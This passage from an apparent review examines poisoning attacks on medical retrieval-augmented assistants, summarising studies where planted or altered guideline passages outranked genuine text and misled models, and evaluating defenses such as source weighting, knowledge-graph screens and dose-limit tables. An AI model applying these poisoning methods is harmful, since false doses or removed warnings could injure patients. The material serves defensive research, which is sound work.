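Independent researchers have tested OpenEvidence on ordinary questions. The preprint *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reviews 11 evaluations from 2024 to 2026. The product avoided inventing citations and did best on questions that guidelines cover, but it sometimes misinterpreted sources that it cited correctly. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), clinicians in six countries rated 88% of its search results as completely or almost entirely accurate. These clinicians also wrote the study, and they used only ten clinical scenarios.

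Neither study reports a test with planted text. The closest available evidence is OpenEvidence's poor result on retracted articles. There is less independent evidence on UpToDate Expert AI. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review for librarians, compares OpenEvidence with an ordinary UpToDate article, not with Expert AI.

### If a false entry gets in

Curation does not change how a retriever scores a passage. In Xian and colleagues' test, the planted passages ranked in the top two for 87% of questions with textbooks, 83% with StatPearls and 83% with PubMed, averaged over the 75 combinations for each corpus. The PubMed figure is doubtful, but the other two show that planted passages also rank highly among carefully edited text.

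Generators don't reliably detect tampering either. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026), the Mount Sinai group that studied discharge notes gave 21 models a patient case and two versions of a guideline excerpt, one authentic and one with a single harmful or misleading change. The models selected the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

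| Change to the guideline | Models chose the altered version |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Wrong dose | 54.2% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
| Marked as an outdated version | 11.9% |

The models were best at detecting the outdated label, which a simple program could also find, and worst at detecting the changes most likely to injure a patient. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, they described the versions as equivalent. A removed warning is especially hard to detect because it leaves no false sentence that could contradict other information. In a real guideline collection, the generator might not have the authentic version to compare against.

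The order of the two versions affected the models' choices more than their content did. The models picked the authentic version 82.3% of the time when it came first and 36.7% when it came second. A planted passage often ranks first, so a system that lists passages by rank would give it this advantage.

The rates in the table are less certain than the overall result. The counts behind the full breakdown add up to 12,002 decisions, although the study included only 10,500. The experiment also measured which excerpt a model preferred, but did not include a search or a full answer to the clinical question.

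No published study appears to have planted false entries in a collection of guidelines or labels, run medical questions through the whole system and graded the answers. *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (2024) found that false documents lowered accuracy most when few of the retrieved documents were correct. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026), Zhang, Zeng and Xin gave models false passages, including excerpts styled as outdated guidelines, and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%. They supplied the passages directly instead of having a system retrieve them.

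The closest test of a complete system comes from outside medicine. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), researchers added false passages to a collection of building rules. When each question had one planted passage, the assistant cited it in all 225 attacked answers, even with official text in the same prompt, and usually cited three or four genuine references alongside it.

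### What a restricted corpus leaves out

Drug labels cover approved uses, so an assistant that searches only labels has little to offer on off-label prescribing, which is common in children and in rare diseases. If it finds nothing, it should tell the user. Otherwise the generator may answer from its training, including any falsehood it learned there. A lack of search results also doesn't show that a drug is safe. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confident but unsupported* that evidence on liver damage is scattered across labels, case reports and curated collections, and that unsupported reassurance about a drug's risk can have serious consequences.

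New treatments cause a similar problem. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that LiverTox doesn't account for emerging literature. But searching more widely doesn't guarantee better answers. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support* reports that ChatGPT-4o was fully accurate 2.5 times as often as OpenEvidence on recently approved treatments for a leaking heart valve. The confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 6.14, so the true difference could be very small.

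Guidance also varies by country. OpenEvidence's terms limit its content to use in the United States and to drugs legally available there. In Benjamin and colleagues' test, the prompts included the doctor's location, but most references still came from the United States. For a child with fever in Kenya, the assistant didn't list malaria as a possible diagnosis. A curated corpus from one country could lead to the same dangerous omission even if every statement in it were true.

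A downloaded copy of a reference source goes out of date because it doesn't change when the editors correct an article. For the prototype in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, developers downloaded 9,559 StatPearls files on 2 March 2025, removed publishing details and references, and uploaded the plain text to cloud storage. If the deleted details included the version date, the generator no longer had the clue that models used best in the guideline test.

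Removing the references also prevents an operator from checking them against a retraction database. A guideline, like a meta-analysis, may rest on a trial that a journal later retracts. The guideline's authority might make the error more persuasive, as it did in the MedMisBench tests.

Someone could also alter the cloud copy after the editors have approved the text. A hospital folder for local protocols carries the same risk if many staff can upload to it. If the publisher digitally signed each entry, the hospital's software could reject any entry that was changed afterward. Local protocols would need a similar approval step. Signatures don't protect against an attacker who changes the text at the publisher before the entry is signed. A compromised supplier could also affect many hospitals at once. UpToDate, for example, has more than 3 million clinician users, according to Fierce Healthcare's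 *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*.

### Ranking by source type

A less restrictive design searches everything but favours trusted sources. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its source. They chose the weights by judgement, giving peer-reviewed articles 0.95, government documents 0.90, blogs 0.50 and unknown sources 0.35.

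In the earlier example, the planted passage scored 0.98, the brelonaxine label 0.74, a trial abstract 0.62 and the kidney warning 0.58. Suppose the planted passage comes from a preprint, which the software treats as an unknown source, and the kidney warning is part of the label. The planted passage's score falls to 0.98 × 0.35 = 0.34, while the other three score 0.67, 0.59 and 0.52. The kidney warning then replaces the planted passage in the top three. If the software mistakes the preprint for a peer-reviewed article, the planted passage scores 0.93 and stays first.

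The measured benefit was much smaller. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of which were false. The defense raised the share of relevant documents in the top five results from 48% to 72%, but lowered the share of false ones only from 32% to 28%. For two of the ten questions, the share of false documents rose. The test favored the defense because every false document carried a low-trust label, and the researchers warn that an attacker could claim a higher-trust label.

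The brelonaxine example is also favourable because its genuine passages fit the question well. With Contriever, Xian and colleagues' five best textbook passages scored on average at most 28% of the question's score against itself. A weight of 0.95 reduces this to 27%, while a planted passage that keeps the question's full score would still have 30% at the lowest weight, 0.30, which applies to AI-generated text. With MedCPT, the genuine passages would score higher than the planted one. Whether the same weights stop an attack could therefore depend on the retriever.

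*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) judges the evidence in more detail, ranking PubMed articles by their reliability, their agreement with other studies and whether their results apply to the patient. Comparing studies could expose a single false result if there are other studies to compare it with.

### Requiring two sources or adding a warning

Another rule is to accept a claim only if two independent sources support it. This would reject a lone preprint that gives brelonaxine's dose as 50 mg, but it would also reject a true discovery that nobody has repeated. Software can't easily judge independence, because a drug label and a journal article may both rest on the same trial. An attacker can plant several texts, too. Tests of *ReliableRAG* (2026), which scores the credibility of documents, used three planted false documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer. These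 would satisfy a rule that only counts documents.

RobustRAG applies a related idea by combining answers based on separate passages. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that RobustRAG cut the success rate of the strongest of eight attacks from 20% to 7%, but lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points under the other seven.

A third design searches curated sources first and turns to the open literature, with a warning, only when those sources have no answer. This keeps most false text away from questions about common drugs. But the questions that trigger the wider search are about rare diseases, new drugs and invented conditions, where there is the least accurate text to retrieve instead. *MIRAGE* (2026) is more cautious. When it classifies the retrieved text as polluted, it blocks that text and instructs the generator to express uncertainty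 and state what would need checking.

The table compares these designs for a single false preprint. In the middle column, the preprint contradicts brelonaxine's label. In the last column, it describes an invented disease that no other text mentions.

| Design | False dose of brelonaxine | Invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Curated sources only | The assistant never sees the preprint and finds 5 mg in the label | The assistant finds no entry and should tell the user |
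| Ranking by source type | The preprint probably drops in rank, unless it carries the wrong source label | The preprint may still rank first, because nothing else fits the question |
| Two independent sources | The false dose fails; 5 mg passes if the label and trial count as independent | The claim fails until a second text repeats it |
| Open literature with a warning | The label answers the question, so the wider search never starts | The user sees the false claim with a warning |

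Strictly limiting the search is the safest choice for doses, because a label normally exists and an error can do serious harm. For a rare disease, the same rule might leave a doctor with no answer. Zhang, Zeng and Xin found that no fixed way of using evidence worked well in all their tests. One method that weighs retrieved text against the model's own knowledge resisted false evidence but scored only 54.8% on PubMedQA, where the model needed genuine evidence.

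Their own system, Med-TrustRouter, chooses a method for each question and keeps the model's unaided answer unless another seems clearly better. Its accuracy averaged 78.9% over seven sets of questions and was 69.2% on the worst. But when a second language model rates the retrieved text as trustworthy, the system skips its usual safety check and uses an answer based on that text. A tampered guideline that the second model wrongly rates as trustworthy could therefore make the answer false.

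## Checking answers against drug and disease databases

An assistant that searches a wide corpus can compare what it finds or writes with a structured database, where a program can look up each fact separately. Alber and colleagues, who also planted false articles in training data, ran the most detailed test of this idea. Their screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but their figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Their database stores facts such as which drug treats which disease, so detecting a wrong dose requires a separate table of dose limits.

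### The knowledge-graph screen step by step

The supplement to Alber and colleagues' paper describes how the screen processes a finished answer:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical statements and rewrites each as a triple. "Brelonaxine relieves chronic hives" becomes brelonaxine, treats, chronic hives. GPT-4 leaves out vague statements, so the screen never checks them.
2. MedCPT embeds the parts of each triple, and the program finds the closest concepts and relation in a knowledge graph. "Lung cancer" can therefore match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program ignores looser ones.
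3. The program looks up whether the graph contains the matched triple. The graph, BIOS, holds 416,302 triples about 21,706 concepts, which software extracted from PubMed abstracts and full papers.
4. If a triple has no match, the program flags the passage as potentially harmful.

The graph contains few negative facts, so the program checks a negative statement by looking up the positive version and reversing the result. This works for "brelonaxine does not treat asthma". But if the graph is missing a true warning that brelonaxine damages the kidneys, the program will also accept the false statement that it does not.

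Alber and colleagues report a recall of 91.9%, the share of harmful passages that the screen flagged, and an F1 score of 85.7%. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, follows from these two figures:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) = 0.803

The supplement also gives 80.3%. Artsi and colleagues give 81.3%, which would raise F1 to 86.3%. They may have copied the wrong figure, since 81.3% is the screen's recall for individual triples.

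### How many flags would be correct

As with the fraud detector Pub-Guard-LLM, this precision depends on the share of test passages that were harmful. The supplement doesn't state that share, but it can be calculated from the accuracy of 78.1%. Let h be the harmful share. The screen missed 0.081h of all passages, and a precision of 80.3% means that it wrongly flagged 0.2255h. Together these make up the 21.9% of passages that it got wrong:

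0.2255h + 0.081h = 0.219, so h ≈ 0.71

About 71% of the test passages were therefore harmful. The screen wrongly flagged 16% of all passages, or about 56% of the harmless ones. Because most passages were harmful, a program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 score of about 83%, only slightly below the screen's 85.7%.

In ordinary use, harmful answers should be much rarer. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful.

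| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 92 | about 5,590 |
| Not flagged | 8 | about 4,310 |

Only about 1.6% of the flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 56% to about 0.9%.

The supplement also reports results for a "manual" version, in which people presumably extracted the triples. Its figures imply a false-alarm rate of 22%, but also that only half of the passages were harmful, so the two versions probably weren't tested on the same passages. Even at 22%, only about 4% of flags would be correct.

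Most of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph and errors in extraction, because the lookup works well. When Alber and colleagues tested it on true triples from the graph and false ones made by shuffling them, precision was 100% and recall 98.8%. They also tried the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links medical terms from more than 200 vocabularies, but it contained only about 11% of the true relationships. With UMLS, the screen's recall rose to 94.5%, but by the same calculation it would have flagged about 92% of harmless passages.

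### What each database can confirm

Several existing databases hold more specific facts about drugs. The table shows what each could confirm about brelonaxine, the invented hives drug.

| Source | What it holds | What it could confirm | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxNorm | Standard names, ingredients, strengths and forms of US drugs | Brelonaxine exists and comes as a 5 mg tablet | Which dose a patient needs |
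| DailyMed | US drug labels | Approved uses, doses and warnings | Most off-label uses |
| DrugBank | 16,568 drug entries, including how the body processes drugs and how they interact | Which enzyme breaks brelonaxine down | Whether a dose suits a patient |
| Interaction and contraindication tables | Drugs that patients should not combine, or should not take with certain conditions | A listed combination is dangerous | Whether an unlisted combination is safe |

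The DrugBank count comes from *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025). *MedicalOS* (2025) describes a prototype that recommends drugs, using as a reference DailyMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of official drug labels. But the prototype also accepts Wikipedia, which loses much of the protection that official labels provide.

Drug interaction databases can find many problems that a language model misses. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison on real patients' medication lists, in which three established databases found 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 found 80. For interactions that can disturb the heart's rhythm, the counts were 85 and 8. Asking GPT-4 specifically about these raised its count only to 19. A database also gives the same result every time, though newer models may find more interactions than GPT-4 did.

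Labels are especially useful for checking safety claims. *LABEL* (2026) found that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, an imbalance the official US label doesn't have. Language models follow the general prose. The researchers plan to add a program that checks every safety answer against the label before the user sees it, but they have not yet built and tested the full system.

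Drug labels are mostly free text, so someone has to turn them into database entries first. *SIDEKICK* (Ashhad et al., 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract uses, contraindications and side effects from US labels. The model also had to copy the line containing each fact, which makes its work easier to check. Its instructions didn't ask for doses, so the extracted entries could not be used to detect a false dose.

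### Why a triple can't catch a wrong dose

Suppose an assistant writes that an adult with chronic hives should take 50 mg of brelonaxine once a day. The screen extracts the claim that brelonaxine treats chronic hives, finds it in the graph, and accepts the answer without checking the dose.

Adding doses to the graph would not be enough if the program still matched them by embedding, because "5 mg" and "50 mg" are similar text. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a program can't enforce exact numerical limits by matching similar meanings. Their system, PharmGraph-Auditor, keeps interactions and allergies in a graph but stores dose limits in ordinary database tables, where a program can compare numbers.

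Such a comparison needs a fully specified dose. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a set of test cases for medication safety, requires every dose to include the amount, unit, route and frequency, and the calculation if the dose depends on weight. A program also needs information on what the drug is for and how well the patient's kidneys work. The drug and the limits below are invented.

| Use | Patient | Route | Dose with normal kidneys | Dose with severe kidney disease |
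|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic hives | Adult | Tablet | 5 to 10 mg once daily | 2.5 mg once daily |
| Chronic hives | Child | Tablet | 0.1 mg per kg once daily | Not allowed |
| Chronic hives | Adult | Injection | 1 mg once daily | 0.5 mg once daily |
| A rare mast-cell disease | Adult | Tablet | 50 mg once daily | 25 mg once daily |

The program can now reject 50 mg for an adult with hives. Without the condition being treated, it would have to accept that dose, which is correct for the mast-cell disease. Weight and kidney function matter too, because the usual 5 mg tablet is two and a half times the right dose for a 20 kg child and twice the right dose for an adult with severe kidney disease. A range check limits the size of an error, but a false starting dose of 10 mg would still pass because it is within the adult range.

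PharmGraph-Auditor applies such rules to prescriptions. A program with fixed rules writes the database queries, so a language model can't invent a field or a limit. If no rule fits the patient exactly, the program uses the most specific broader rule it can find, or the standard adult dose if there is none. The program reports missing patient data instead of guessing. But if the database lacks brelonaxine's kidney rule, the program might use the adult dose and approve 5 mg for a patient who should take 2.5 mg.

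Zhu and colleagues report that, on real hospital prescriptions, the system's F1 score was 13.4% higher than that of traditional rule-based software, and that the system found more problems than human experts did. These tests used ordinary prescriptions, not answers based on planted text.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) also offers evidence for letting code decide which rule applies. It tested whether 28 language models changed their advice when the patient's details changed. The models were better at applying a safety rule than at withdrawing it when it no longer applied. They often kept a warning even after their output acknowledged that the patient didn't have the condition that called for it. A model used as a checker could therefore give many unnecessary warnings.

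### Claim-by-claim checks of answers

Other recent systems check each claim in an answer separately. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against both the retrieved passages and a knowledge graph, then combines the scores. The passage check offers no protection from a planted passage, which would support the false claim. In one example, a claim that a common painkiller was safe for children who should not take it scored 0.93 against the passages but 0.05 against the graph. The combined score was 0.18, so the system rejected the claim.

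The graph helps only if it covers the claim. Ji and colleagues tested two graphs, which covered 62.7% and 94.2% of the concept pairs in the claims. With the text check alone, the system marked 29.2% of claims as contradicted. Adding the smaller graph raised this to 34.2%, while adding the larger one lowered it to 25.2%. Ji and colleagues attribute the extra contradictions to missing entries in the smaller graph.

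The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The system scored claims differently with the two graphs, and it ignored unclear graph results only with the larger one. For one of the three generators, the smaller graph halved the share of contradicted claims. A lower share could mean fewer false alarms or more missed errors, so Ji and colleagues compared the verdicts with human judgments on claims where the text check and the combined check disagreed. They report agreement of 63.4% and 69.8%, but these rates must cover some other set of claims. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, only one can match the human's, so the rates on those claims can't add up to more than 100%.

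*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that built MedMisBench) presents FAITH, a system that checks claims against the UMLS, which Alber and colleagues found too sparse. FAITH can follow a chain of several links between two concepts, and it scores a claim higher if the chain is short and its relations resemble the one claimed. If a concept is missing from the graph, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

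FAITH's scores correlated fairly well (0.70) with the ratings of 20 British clinicians, although the test used only 16 questions. It was less accurate at finding the claim a clinician had marked as the worst error, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. But that claim was among the five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6% of cases, so FAITH could help a reviewer decide which claims to check first.

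The two ways of treating missing entries have opposite weaknesses. Alber and colleagues' screen would probably flag an answer about bixonimania, but also many true statements about new drugs. FAITH would exclude the invented disease from the score, so the answer could still score well on its other claims. An assistant could instead show the user which claims it couldn't verify.

### Checking before or after the answer

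A system can check retrieved passages before the generator reads them, or check the answer afterward.

| Problem | Check of passages before generation | Check of the answer afterward |
|---|---|---|
| False dose in a planted passage | Removes the passage if the database has the right dose | Flags or blocks the answer |
| False claim learned in training | Can't detect it | Can flag it |
| True warning pushed out of the prompt | May bring it back by removing the planted passage | Misses it unless the program looks up warnings itself |
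| True finding too new for the database | May remove it | Can show it as unverified |

Checking retrieved passages also takes longer than checking answers. MedRAGChecker processes about 180 claims a minute on one graphics processor, and answers in the study usually contained three to five claims, so checking an answer usually takes less than two seconds. If a system retrieved 16 passages with five claims each, checking them all would take nearly half a minute. The operator could avoid this delay by checking passages when they enter the corpus, but couldn't compare doses with a particular patient's details until someone asked a question.

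Some systems filter retrieved passages before generation without using a drug database. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) remove passages that are unusually dense in words from the question and its likely answer. They tested this filter against Zou and colleagues' attack on general-knowledge questions and report performance close to that of the original systems. Like Xian and colleagues' distance-based filter, it doesn't check facts, so it might remove a short, genuine dosing instruction that is also dense in such words.

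*Cordon-MAS* (2026), a defense against planted text, is stricter. The model that writes the answer may use only claims the system has already certified, and it must flag when those claims are not enough. This protection depends on the certification step, since a false claim that passes will look verified.

*Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic assistant for clinics with few resources, avoids the problem by refusing dose questions. Code screens the clinician's text before the model runs, so the refusal doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The screen made no errors on 21 test questions, but a test that small can't rule out an error rate above 10%. The refusal also protects against planted doses, but a doctor who needs a dose has to look elsewhere.

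Few results show how fact checks perform under deliberate poisoning. Zhang, Zeng and Xin tested Med-TrustRouter on false evidence that included reversed contraindications, but they used a second language model rather than a drug database to judge that evidence. The system can have the second model check the answer from the question alone, which keeps the planted passage from influencing the check. The researchers tuned the system so that in at least 70% of poisoned cases it avoids any action that would overturn a correct answer, which is a low minimum for decisions about drugs.

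### If the checking database is wrong

The main objection to these checks is that the database can contain false facts too. BIOS was built from PubMed, and Scorpius showed that one fabricated abstract can add a false link to a graph built this way. If an assistant searches PubMed and then checks its answer against such a graph, the same abstract could introduce a false claim into the answer and cause the check to confirm it.

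Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that FAITH performed worse when they added random false links equal to 20% of its graph. An attacker would probably need far fewer, because FAITH uses the shortest chain between two concepts, and one false link joining them directly would be the shortest possible chain. Zhao and colleagues have shown that well-chosen false facts in a graph can mislead systems that search it for answers.

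A database maintained by hand is harder to poison but slower to include new drugs and newly discovered interactions. Drug labels avoid part of this delay, since a new drug normally has a label when it goes on sale. But the label may not mention a rare side effect until many patients have taken the drug.

The best reply to the objection is to check answers against a source independent of the one searched. An assistant that searches journal articles could check doses against official labels, so an attacker would have to change both to get a false dose through. If the assistant already searches labels, this check would catch the generator's mistakes but not errors in the labels themselves, so an interaction table from another organisation would be more useful.

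Two databases can still share an error if they rely on the same trial or if the same language model misread the same label for both. Operators therefore need to know where each entry came from. PharmGraph-Auditor stores the source text with every extracted fact, so a pharmacist can trace a suspicious limit back to the original document.

Facts about one patient are the hardest to check against an independent source. *CuraView* (2026) checks discharge summaries against a graph of the patient's own record that links each drug to allergies, test results and notes that a doctor stopped it. This can reveal that a summary lists a drug the patient no longer takes. But like comparing notes with prescriptions, it can't detect an error that is repeated throughout the record.
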